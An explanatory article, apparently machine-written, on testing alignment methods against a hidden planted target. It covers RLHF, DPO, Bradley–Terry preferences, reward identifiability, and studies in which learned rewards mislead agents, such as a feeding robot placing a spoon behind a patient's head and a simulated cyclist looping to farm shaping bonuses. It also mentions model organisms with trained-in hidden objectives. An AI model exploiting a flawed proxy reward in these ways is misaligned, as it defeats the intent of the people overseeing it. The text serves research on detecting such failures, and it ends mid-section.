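# Testing Alignment Methods on Tasks with a Planted Known Target

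## What a planted-target test is

Alignment methods are techniques for making an AI system pursue what people intend. A planted-target test checks whether such a method works. The experimenter chooses an objective in advance, hides it from the method, lets the method learn from feedback based on it, and then measures how well the result meets the objective. This hidden objective, the planted target, can be a formula that awards points in a simulated world, scores assigned by a large language model, or a list of correct answers.

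Researchers plant a target because they have no definitive record of what real users want. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on its customers' ratings, and the ratings rise. The chatbot may be giving better help, or it may be giving longer and more flattering replies that customers happen to rate well. The company can't tell which from the ratings alone.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's choices between short video clips. They described two ways to evaluate the agents. If a known formula generates the choices, the experimenter can use it to score the agent. If there is no formula, people can only watch the agent and judge how well it does. They noted that the second case is where their method would be practically useful. Researchers therefore get scores only on tasks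 that don't need the method, and hope the results carry over to practical use.

Cost is another reason. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted to measure small effects at many points. That takes far more labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they had a large model judge 100,000 comparisons instead.

### Target, teacher, learner, score

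Every planted-target test has four parts. The *target* is the objective that the experimenter knows. The *teacher* turns the target into feedback, and may be a program, a model or a person. The *learner* is the method under test, which receives the feedback but never the target. The *score* compares the learner's result with the target.

In the robot experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the target was the reward built into each of eight simulated tasks, a formula based on distances, positions and velocities. One teacher was a program that chose whichever of two clips had earned more reward. The other was a group of contractors, who read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then compared clips lasting a second or two. The learner received only the choices. The experimenters scored the trained robot by how much of the built-in reward it earned and compared it with a robot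 trained directly on that reward.

The target must be hidden carefully because the environment can reveal it. If a simulation ends as soon as the robot falls over, for example, the ending alone shows that the robot fell. Christiano and colleagues altered their robot tasks to keep the environment from revealing the goal.

A learner can also score well by luck. In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built a set of small diagnostic tasks, which they compare to unit tests in software. Two of the tasks are nearly identical, but every step earns +1 in one and −1 in the other, so the best behaviour is to keep going in the +1 task and stop at once in the −1 task. Two implementations of a popular imitation algorithm matched the expert in the +1 task and did worse than random in the −1 task. They had a built-in bias towards prolonging the episode, which would have looked like learning if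 they had been tested only on the +1 task.

This is a good reason to plant more than one target. *CRED* (2026), which presents a method for choosing which comparisons to show a user, simulates ten users, each with different weights on the features of a task. To keep the ten from resembling one another, the researchers drew 1,000 random sets of weights, grouped them into clusters and used the cluster centres.

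In tests of oversight, the experimenter hides the target from the teacher too. The teacher in these tests is an overseer, a person or weaker model that judges a stronger model's work without knowing the correct answers.

### Learning from comparisons

Many of these tests concern methods that learn from comparisons, and a few terms recur. A *reward function* assigns behaviour a number, with higher numbers for better behaviour. A *policy* is the system's rule for choosing actions or replies. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to earn more reward. With a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to each possible reply to a prompt.

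Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is used when nobody can write down the reward function. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) breaks it into three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow a user's questions. Second, they collect people's preferences between replies and use them to train a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and a reply and outputs a single score. Third, they use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards replies that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a *proxy* because training optimizes its score in place of what people want.

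*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains the policy directly, without a separate reward model. For each comparison, DPO raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, with a larger push when the model currently has the pair the wrong way round. The trained model still defines an implicit reward. Up to an amount that depends only on the prompt, this reward is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the reply's probability under the trained model to its probability under the model that training started from.

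RLHF and DPO both assume that people's choices come from a hidden reward function. This is a guess about real people, but in a planted-target test with a programmed teacher, the experimenter makes it true by using a reward function to generate the teacher's choices.

The usual form of the assumption is the Bradley–Terry rule, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

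If reply A has reward 3 and reply B has reward 2, then r(B) − r(A) is −1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the teacher prefers A with probability 1/1.37, or about 73%. Equal rewards give 50%, and a gap of 5 in A's favor gives 99.3%. As Lambert points out, only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the probabilities. A programmed teacher uses this rule to turn rewards into noisy choices, and the learner uses the same rule to search for the rewards that would make the observed choices most probable.

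The experimenter decides how noisy the teacher is. Gao and colleagues had theirs always prefer the higher-scoring reply, because sampled choices had given them noisier results. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) includes a noisy teacher in its simulations and rescales the target until the average Bradley–Terry preference probability is 0.9. This keeps the noise comparable between tasks with very different reward scales. Under Bradley–Terry, mistakes almost never happen when the reward gap is large, but real raters still make them, so Christiano and colleagues had their learner assume a 10% chance that any given answer was random.

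### A worked example

A planted target might reward accuracy and penalize length: r = 2 × accuracy − length. Suppose length happens to equal accuracy in every reply the experimenter collects for training. Then r also equals length in those replies, and a learner trained on them learns to score replies by length alone.

| Reply | Accuracy | Length | Target's score | Learner's score (length) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
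| Training reply 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training reply 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Training reply 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| New reply, long and wrong | 0 | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| New reply, short and accurate | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The learner's scores equal the target's on all of these replies, so it ranks every training pair correctly and gets the Bradley–Terry probabilities exactly right. Neither more comparisons of the same sort nor a held-out test set of similar replies would expose the error.

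Given the two new replies, the learner picks the long, wrong one. *Regret* is the best available behaviour's score under the true target minus the chosen behaviour's score, which here is 2 − (−3) = 5. A Bradley–Terry teacher using the true target would prefer the short, accurate reply 99.3% of the time, but the learner's scores imply a rate below 5%.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) planted a reward in a simulated task where a robot arm feeds a patient with a spoon, and trained a reward model on 52,326 comparisons. The model got 97.6% of unseen comparisons right, but a robot trained on its learned reward earned −27 under the planted reward, while a robot trained on the planted reward itself earned 129.

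The reward model had learned the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, while the target used the absolute distance. The two measures agree when the spoon approaches the mouth from the front, as it did in nearly all the training runs. But under the learned reward, a spoon behind the patient's head scored better than a spoon at the mouth. The learned reward also gave the failing robot a higher score than the successful one, 277 to 124, so the fault was in the reward and not in the robot's training. The result was worse on an itch-scratching task, where the reward model got 92.8% of comparisons right but the robot trained on it succeeded only about 1% of the time, compared with 97% for a robot trained on the planted reward.

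### What "recovered" can mean

Did the length scorer recover the target? That depends on which of three things "recovered" means.

It could mean that the learner has the *same function*, with scores that match the target's on every possible reply. The length scorer matches the target only where length equals accuracy, which includes all of the training data. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a similar case in a small grid world, where the learner's task was easier because it was given the true reward numbers. Its learned reward closely matched the target on the training data. The researchers then tested it on situations they made up by hand, and found that adding many goal blocks to the grid drove its output to a large negative number, so it had learned a different function from the target.

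An exact match isn't necessary, though. The function 2 × accuracy − length + 7 differs from the target on every reply but leads to all the same choices. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) defined a distance between reward functions that ignores differences of this kind. Computing it requires choosing the situations on which to compare the two functions. They proved that a small distance guarantees a small regret if those situations adequately cover the ones that the trained policies get into. This condition matters because, on the training replies alone, the length scorer correlates perfectly with the target.

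A looser meaning is the *same ranking*. The function 10 × accuracy − 5 × length puts every pair of replies in the right order, although it turns a 73% preference into a 99.3% one. The standard check on a reward model is its ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it gives the preferred reply the higher score. Researchers can compute this from labels alone, without the target.

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) used a planted target to test whether reward models with higher ranking accuracy produce larger true gains. They treated one reward model as the truth and trained four language models against each of 13 others. The rank correlation between accuracy and true gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings, even for variants of the accuracy measure that they had designed to do better.

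Their theory suggests that the number of mistakes predicts so little partly because some mistakes help. In one simulation, the true reward was 1 for the best output, 0.8 for a mediocre output that the policy already favoured, and −1 for everything else. Training on these rewards drew the policy to the mediocre output, where it stalled. When the researchers falsely gave that output a reward of −1, the policy moved directly to the best one.

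The third meaning is the *same behaviour when optimized*. To test for it, one trains a policy on the learned score, or lets the score choose directly, and measures the regret. This comes closest to what people care about, but a wrong function can pass. Suppose a learner that scores accuracy alone chooses among three replies: one with accuracy 3 and length 0, one with accuracy 2 and length 3, and one with accuracy 1 and length 0. Their target scores are 6, 1 and 2. The learner picks the first reply and has no regret. If that reply is removed, the learner picks the one worth 1 over the one worth 2.

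Gleave and colleagues also make the point that good behaviour can hide a wrongly learned reward. In their example, the user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent behaves perfectly while A is available, but when it isn't, the agent chooses C, the user's least preferred option. Behaviour can also make a good learned reward look bad, if the policy's training fails.

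Behaviour also depends on how long training runs. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) tracked both rewards and found that, for the first few passes through the data, training on a proxy could raise the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. With enough further training on the proxy, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, an effect called overoptimization. A single regret figure therefore applies to one learner, one set of options and one amount of training.

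### An older relative: parameter recovery

Cognitive scientists, who fit statistical models to people's choices, routinely run a check called parameter recovery that works in much the same way. As *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) describes it, researchers simulate data from a model with known parameter values, fit the model to the simulated data, and compare the fitted values with the known ones. The known values are the target, the simulation is the teacher, and the fitting procedure is the learner.

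Their example is a player choosing between two slot machines, one paying out 20% of the time and the other 80%. The model has a learning rate, for how strongly each outcome shifts the player's expectations, and an "inverse temperature", for how consistently the player picks the machine that looks better. Wilson and Collins simulated 1,000 players with different values, each making 1,000 choices. The fit returned both parameters fairly well as long as the inverse temperature lay between about 1 and 10. Very consistent players all behave almost identically, so their choices hold little information about exactly how consistent they are. (Whether unlimited feedback would single out the target is the question of identifiability.)

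Failing this check is stronger evidence than passing it. *A tutorial on fitting joint models of M/EEG and behavior*, a guide to modelling brain recordings and choices together, explains that a procedure which cannot recover parameters from its own simulations will give misleading estimates on real data, even if the model is completely true. Wilson and Collins call the check a best-case scenario, because the process behind real behaviour is probably much more complex than any model of it. A planted-target test in which the teacher follows Bradley–Terry and the learner assumes Bradley–Terry is also a best case, because the learner starts with a correct theory of its teacher, and no one has such a theory of people.

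### Ways of planting a target

The simplest way to plant a target is to program a reward into a simulated world. Language models' replies are hard to grade by formula, so experimenters can replace human judges with a *gold reward model* and treat its scores as the truth. When replies can be checked, a written rule or a known answer can decide which of two is better. Oversight tests use a hidden answer key. Some experimenters teach people a goal, or pay them to adopt one, and have them give the feedback. Others train an objective into a model, which makes it a *model organism*, and ask auditors to find the objective. In these last two cases, the experimenter knows the intended goal but still has to check that the people or model adopted it.

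## Theory: when feedback can reveal the target

Before running a planted-target test, a researcher can often work out on paper whether the feedback could reveal the target. A target is *identifiable* if unlimited feedback of a given kind would be enough to determine it, apart from differences that do not affect behaviour. The target in the worked example rewarded accuracy and penalized length. It was not identifiable because length equalled accuracy in every training reply.

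### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

The oldest results concern inverse reinforcement learning, in which a learner watches an expert act and infers what reward the expert is pursuing. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full set of rewards under which an observed policy is best, and found that the set is large. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, it always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, because every policy is then equally good. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that makes the expert's policy beat the alternatives most clearly. This rule gives the learner an answer, but it comes from the researcher, not from the expert's behaviour.

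Some of these differences are harmless. A year earlier, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, had studied *reward shaping*, the practice of adding bonuses along the way to speed up training. Careless bonuses can change the goal. When Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a destination, it learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus forever. Ng, Harada and Russell's remedy was to give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and to pay only for changes in potential:

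R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. Without discounting (γ = 1), moving from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 5 adds 5 to the reward and moving back subtracts 5, so a loop adds nothing. They proved that potential-based shaping never changes which policies are best, and that no other change, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, guarantees this in every environment.

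A learner that returns R′ when the experimenter planted R may have the wrong number for every step and still behave perfectly.

### What each kind of feedback leaves open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) made this systematic in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They put two rewards in the same group if both would generate exactly the same data. Even unlimited data can then reveal only the target's group, not the target itself. This does no harm if every reward in the group leads to the behaviour the experimenter wants. The table gives their results for several kinds of data, all of which assume that the learner has the right theory of how the data arose.

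| Unlimited data of this kind | What stays open |
|---|---|
| The best policy, including all equally good actions | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| The policy of a noisy expert, who takes better actions more often | Shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among its possible outcomes |
| The total reward of every full episode | Shaping with zero potential at the start, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
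| Noisy Bradley–Terry comparisons of full episodes | Shaping with equal potential at every starting state, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
| Noisy Bradley–Terry comparisons of fragments of any length | Only rewards for impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments of any length | At least the overall scale of the rewards, and in some environments more |

A noisy teacher reveals more than an error-free one, whose choices show only which of two rewards is higher. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a teacher makes more mistakes when the two rewards are closer, so the rate of mistakes also shows how far apart they are.

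Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example in which error-free comparisons of outcomes cannot reveal the target. An agent can play safe and get 0, or gamble on a fair coin toss that pays 11 if it wins and −10 if it loses. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should take it. If winning paid 9, the gamble would be worth −0.5 and the agent should refuse. In both cases the teacher ranks winning above safety and safety above losing, so the learner cannot work out from any number of these comparisons whether to gamble.

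With enough comparisons, a Bradley–Terry teacher would reveal whether winning has a reward of 11 or 9. It prefers safety to winning about once in 60,000 comparisons if the reward is 11, and about once in 8,100 if it is 9. A learner with a thousand comparisons would probably see no such mistakes in either case. Identifiability assumes unlimited data, so a target can be identifiable in theory but impossible to recover in any feasible experiment.

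Most of the ambiguity in the table does harm only when the agent leaves the environment where it learned. Suppose a learner sees only that an expert takes the fair gamble. The rewards could be 11 for winning and −10 for losing, or the other way round, since both average 0.5. If the agent then moves to an environment where the gamble wins 90% of the time, the gamble is worth 8.9 under the first assignment and −7.9 under the second. Skalse and colleagues proved that data of this kind put no limit on an action's average learned reward wherever the odds in the new environment differ from those in the old one. The proof requires rewards that depend on how a step turns out, as they do in the gamble.

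In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) considered an expert whose choices are noisy in a known way. They found that observing the same expert under two different discount factors, or in environments that differ enough, recovers the reward up to a constant.

### The constant shift

Knowing a reward only up to a constant is sometimes not enough, because adding a constant to the reward for every step can change which behavior is best. Knox and colleagues consider a grid world in which each step gives a reward of −1 and the episode ends when the agent reaches a goal. If the goal is five steps away, going straight there earns −5 and wandering for 20 steps earns −20, so the agent should take the shortest route. Adding 2 to the reward for every step changes these totals to 5 and 20, so the agent should now stay away from the goal for as long as it can.

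Comparisons of equal-length segments cannot distinguish these two rewards. Adding a constant c to the reward at every step raises the total of an n-step segment by c × n. If both segments have n steps, the difference between their totals does not change, so the Bradley–Terry probability does not change either.

The constant shift does no harm if all episodes last equally long, because it then adds the same amount to every policy's total. Knox and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why researchers often force their tasks to a fixed length. It also explains why researchers generally don't worry about the constant in a chatbot's reward model, which gives each reply a single score. Freire and colleagues test the case where the constant does matter with twin tasks, one giving +1 per step and the other −1.

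Comparing fragments of different lengths would determine the constant. If a step has a reward of −1, a Bradley–Terry teacher prefers doing nothing to taking one step 73% of the time. If the reward is 1, that falls to 27%. This is why the table shows almost no ambiguity for fragments of any length, although Knox and colleagues found serious ambiguity for fragments of equal length.

A different kind of teacher would also solve the problem. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons always yield a reward with the correct optimal policies if the teacher judges segments by how far their actions fall short of the best available ones, and the learner knows this. Adding 2 to the reward for each step changes this teacher's choices, because a step towards the goal, which had been a good move, becomes a mistake. Knox and colleagues also taught people a target and found that this model predicted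 their choices better than the usual one did.

### Preferences and irrationality

So far the learner has known how its teacher turns rewards into choices, but nobody knows this about people. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A person would conclude that the student underestimated the work, but a learner that assumes the student plans well might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night.

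In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argued that it is never possible to decide between such explanations from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into a policy and contains all the person's skill, biases and errors. The learner sees only the policy, p(R). Armstrong and Mindermann generously assume that the learner knows this policy perfectly, so watching longer would add nothing.

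Any reward is consistent with the observed behaviour, because for each reward there is a planner that ignores it and produces that behaviour. A learner that knows nothing about the reward has no safe policy, because for every policy there is some reward under which its regret is at least half of the worst possible.

The natural reply is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and found that three absurd explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be:

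- The person wants nothing, and just behaves this way.
- The person wants exactly to take each action that they take, and plans perfectly.
- The person wants exactly to avoid each action that they take, and plans as badly as possible.

The sensible explanation, they argue, is longer because it has to specify every human bias, down to why an irrelevant number sways people's bids for chocolate more than their bids for wine. This is a conjecture, which they support with evidence from psychology, such as people's disagreements about what is rational. The argument also depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest.

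Even if the conjecture is wrong, one of their results shows that preferring simple explanations isn't enough to identify what a person wants. Reversing both halves of the sensible explanation, so that the person wants the opposite of what they seem to want and pursues it backwards, makes the description barely longer. The reversed person behaves identically in every environment, so more data won't help. The learner needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to want or how well they plan, which it can't get from watching people. They point out that people agree fairly well about each other's mistakes, so people must share some assumptions of this kind.

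Shah and colleagues accepted the theorem and tested how much a few assumptions would help. They simulated demonstrators with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence in small grid worlds, and assumed that each demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks. One learner used 7,000 tasks with known rewards to learn the demonstrator's habits, then inferred the rewards of 1,000 others. Another had no known rewards but started from the assumption that the demonstrator was close to rational. They scored each learner by the share of the maximum true reward that an agent would earn by planning perfectly with the inferred reward.

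| Learner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Learns the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learns planner and reward together, starting near rational | 86.4% |
| Assumes a noisily rational demonstrator | 79.7% |
| Assumes a perfectly rational demonstrator | 67.0% |
| Learns planner and reward together, with no such start | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The flexible learners also lost some performance because they used a neural network that plans only approximately. When the demonstrator was rational, an exact model of rational planning scored 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the learner with known rewards. But the exact model scored 8.7% when the demonstrator made noisy choices.

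A researcher can test assumptions about a teacher wherever the teacher's reward is known. Applying the result to other tasks requires assuming that the teacher has the same biases there. Shah and colleagues call this assumption strong, because people probably use different shortcuts for different tasks. When the teachers are real people, claiming to know what they want in the "known" tasks is itself a normative assumption.

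Modelling the teacher's biases seems worthwhile. *Human irrationality* (2021) finds that a learner that wrongly assumes the teacher is rational can do worse than one that ignores the teacher's behaviour altogether. It also finds that a learner with a correct model of the biases can infer more about the reward than it could from a rational teacher's choices. As with Bradley–Terry noise, the learner can get information from mistakes if it understands how they arise.

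### Means mistaken for ends

Even a fully rational teacher can mislead a learner. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy imagine a woman who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

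They built a three-state world to show how badly this can go wrong. State 1 gives no reward, and an agent that tries to leave it usually has to wait a long time. State 2 gives a reward of −1 per step, and the agent may stay or move on. State 3 gives a large reward and then sends the agent back to state 1. Suppose the large reward is 20 and each attempt to leave state 1 succeeds 1 time in 100. A full round then takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best the agent can do.

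Now a teacher compares short clips of single moves. She prefers a clip that ends in state 2 to one that ends in state 1, because state 2 leads to the prize. The learner, like most in this field, treats her choices as judgments of only the rewards inside each clip. Marklund and colleagues proved that with unlimited comparisons of this kind, it learns each state's long-term *value* in place of the state's reward. In this example, with state 1 set to 0, the learned rewards are about 18.6 for state 2 and 19.8 for state 3.

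An agent that maximizes these rewards moves to state 2 and stays there. It earns 18.6 per step under the learned reward, compared with 0.38 for going round. Its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible average in this world. Longer clips give the learner a mixture of reward and value, but even a small amount of value in the mixture produces the same result if the prize is large enough and the wait is long enough.

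The theorems about severe misalignment apply only to this small world. Marklund and colleagues expect similar problems wherever the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and some state on the way to them is easy to occupy. They concede that their exact definition of mixing reward with value is probably too strict for real settings.

Here the comparisons single out one answer, up to a constant, but it is the wrong one, so more data would only make the learner more confident in it. A planted-target test with the usual programmed teacher would not expose this fault, because that teacher does judge clips by the rewards inside them.

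### Labellers who want different things

Developers also pool comparisons from many people, who may disagree for reasons the data do not record. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on such a pool ranks replies by their *Borda count*. This voting rule scores each option by how often it beats the others.

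Suppose 60% of labellers rank three replies in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If the data contain every pair equally often, the win rates are as follows.

| Reply | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

The reward model ranks B first, although most labellers prefer A to B. If C is removed from the data, the model ranks A first. The top reply therefore depends on which other replies the developers happened to include, and nobody can tell from the single score that there were two groups.

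The learner can't distinguish disagreement between people from one person's indecision if it sees only comparisons between A and B. A population in which 60% always pick A and 40% always pick B produces the same record as one person who slightly prefers A and picks it 60% of the time.

One response is to learn a spread for each reply as well as an average. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that comparisons alone can't identify both, because multiplying every average and every spread by ten leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. It proposes also asking labellers about single replies, such as whether a reply is above a fixed threshold. In theory, two different thresholds are enough to recover both quantities, and they did so in a simulation with a planted target.

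### Measuring the distance between rewards

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) explains that EPIC, a distance defined by Gleave and colleagues, removes harmless differences between rewards in two stages.

The first stage removes shaping. EPIC takes each step's reward, subtracts the average reward for steps out of the state where the step began, and adds the discounted average for steps out of the state where it ended. A potential changes all the steps out of a state by the same amount, so it is also in these averages and cancels. The second stage computes the correlation ρ between the two resulting rewards and converts it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for perfect agreement to 1 for exact opposition. Correlation ignores scale and constant shifts, but in a task that can end early, a constant shift can turn an agent away from its goal. For EPIC to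 detect such a shift, the comparison has to include the state after the ending, with its reward of 0.

In experiments by Gleave and colleagues, this distance predicted how well policies trained on a learned reward would do, even in environments the learner had not seen. But the averages in the first stage include steps that the training data never covered. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* criticizes EPIC for this because a learned reward's values on those steps may be meaningless.

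*STARC* (2023) proves that no distance built like EPIC is *sound*. A distance is sound if a small value always guarantees a small regret relative to what is at stake. The coin toss gives an example. Suppose the safe option has a reward of 0 under both the target and the learned reward. The target gives 100 for winning and −99 for losing, so the gamble has an expected reward of 0.5. The learned reward gives 99 and −100, so the gamble has an expected reward of −0.5. The two rewards have a correlation above 0.9999 across the three outcomes, yet the gamble is the better action under the target and the worse one under the learned reward. The large difference between winning and losing dominates the correlation, but it averages out in the expected reward and so doesn't affect which action is best.

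STARC distances remove these swings as well. To compute one, the researcher first converts each reward to a standard form that ignores both shaping and how an action's average reward is divided among its outcomes, then rescales both rewards to the same size and measures how far apart they are. In the coin toss, the two rewards would reduce to +0.5 and −0.5 for the gamble, which are far apart. The researcher must know the odds of each outcome in the environment to do this.

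### Low error without low regret

Most researchers use simpler scores. In robotics, they often compare the learned weights on a task's features with the planted ones. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, proved that learned weights can be arbitrarily close to the planted ones without matching them and still allow unlimited regret. In one example, a robot plans a path for a user who gives a short route and a smooth one equal weights of 0.5. Estimates of 0.4 and 0.6, and of 0.6 and 0.4, are equally close to the target, but their regrets are 0.08 and 0.52. When the robot has a different destination, the first estimate has the higher regret, 0.17 compared with 0. Across three simulated robot tasks, the average correlation between closeness of weights and reward earned was only 0.41 to 0.45.

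Error on held-out data has a similar weakness, because the average error can be small even when the error on a rare behaviour is large, and optimization can select that behaviour. Suppose a learned score is correct except that it overrates one behaviour by 10 points, and that behaviour makes up 1 in 10,000 test cases. The average error is 0.001, but an agent that maximizes the learned score may choose that behaviour every time, with a regret of up to 10.

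If an agent chooses one behaviour from a list, each behaviour makes up at least a share p of the data, and the average error over the data is ε, then the regret is guaranteed to be at most ε/p. This is because the errors on the chosen behaviour and the best one can add up to at most ε/p. With ten equally common behaviours and an average error of 0.001, this limit is 0.01. With a million, it is 1,000, which makes the guarantee worthless, and a language model has far more than a million possible replies.

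Fluri and co-authors proved general versions of both halves in 2024. For a given data distribution, a low enough error guarantees low regret, but for any fixed error there are realistic distributions under which regret can still be high. Similarly, the feeding robot of Tien and colleagues put its spoon behind the patient's head even though its learned reward was 97.6% accurate.

### Which sets of rewards are learnable

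Identifiability assumes unlimited feedback. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, asked when a finite amount is enough. In their setting, each reply is either good or bad. A fixed language model generates several candidate replies to each prompt, and the learner has to pick a good one after training on candidates that labellers have marked. If at least a fifth of the model's replies are good, 23 candidates are enough to include a good one 99% of the time, so the hard part is identifying it.

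Whether feedback can reveal the target depends on the *reward class*, the set of targets that the learner considers possible. Take a list of pairs of replies, each pair answering some prompt. The class *shatters* the list if, for every way of labeling one reply in each pair good and the other bad, some target in the class matches all the labels. The *alignment dimension* is the length of the longest list that the class shatters. Hanneke and colleagues proved that a class is learnable exactly when its alignment dimension is finite.

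Suppose every possible target has the form "a reply is good if it is no longer than some limit", with the limit unknown. No such target makes the longer of two replies good and the shorter one bad, so the class can't shatter even one pair and its dimension is 0. The learner can succeed without training or finding the limit, by always picking the shortest candidate. If the class also includes targets that require a minimum length, the dimension rises to 1, because the learner must now find out whether to prefer shorter or longer replies. If the class contains every possible way of marking replies to infinitely many prompts, the dimension is infinite and no finite training set is enough.

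The theorem assumes that the labels contain no errors and that the true target is in the learner's class. A planted-target test can satisfy both conditions by design. With human values, nobody knows whether a learner's class contains the target.

### What an unidentifiable target tests

When the data can't single out the target, something other than the data determines what the learner returns. Skalse and colleagues note that if an agent moves to an environment with very different states, its learned reward there depends mostly on the learning algorithm's *inductive bias*, its built-in tendency to favour some answers over others. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly describes the reward behind RLHF as only partly identified and limited by which comparisons the data cover.

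In the accuracy and length example, every training reply has equal accuracy and length, so any two weights that add up to 1 give the right score on all of them. Many learning algorithms favour small weights, and such a learner would settle on 0.5 and 0.5. If the experimenter had planted 0.5 × accuracy + 0.5 × length, the learner would recover the target perfectly and score new replies correctly too. With the actual target, 2 × accuracy − length, the same learner trained on the same data picks the long, wrong reply and has a regret of 5. The results differ only because the first target happens to match the small weights the learner favours.

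An experimenter can check for this by planting several targets that all produce the same feedback. A learner whose answer depends only on the feedback must give the same answer for all of them, so it can be right about at most one, apart from harmless differences. To test learning instead of luck, the experimenter needs data that distinguish the targets, which here means adding replies whose length and accuracy differ.

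## Programmed rewards in simulated worlds

In video games, grid worlds and robot simulators, the planted target can be a few lines of code. A program answers the learner's comparison questions by adding up the reward in each clip. Its answers cost almost nothing, so researchers can run the same test dozens of times and change one thing at a time.

### A few hundred comparisons

Christiano and colleagues trained each of their eight simulated robots on the built-in reward, on a program's comparisons, and on 700 comparisons by a person. With 700 of the program's comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as those trained on the built-in reward, and with 1,400 they did slightly better. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also rewarded behaviour that usually comes just before a reward.

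Human answers were typically between half as useful and just as useful as the program's. The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot, which learned much better from people. People were instructed to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which apparently helped more than the built-in reward's small bonus for staying upright. The comparison is rough because each human result comes from one run, while the other results average five runs, and because one of the researchers gave the feedback for two of the eight robots.

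The seven Atari games were harder. On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 programmed answers were enough to match or nearly match an agent trained on the game's score. On Breakout and Space Invaders, the agent improved a lot but never matched one trained on the score. People answered 5,500 questions per game, and their answers often worked about as well as 40% fewer programmed ones. In the racing game Enduro, training on human answers worked better than training on the score. An agent that drives at random rarely passes another car, so it rarely scores, but the human judges rewarded any progress towards passing.

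In Ant and Enduro, people helped by adding information that the formula lacked, so a high score under the target doesn't prove that the teacher was judging by it.

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so the rallies went on forever. The reward model had learned only part of the target from the early clips, and the policy then reached situations those clips didn't cover.

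### Teachers with flaws

A program that always prefers the clip with more reward is an unrealistically good teacher. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark with six simulated teachers, five of which have one flaw or quirk each.

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the clip with more reward |
| Stochastic | Chooses by the Bradley–Terry rule, so it errs mostly on close calls |
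| Mistake | Answers like the Oracle, but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Refuses to answer if neither clip earns enough reward |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the two rewards are close |
| Myopic | Gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the step after it |

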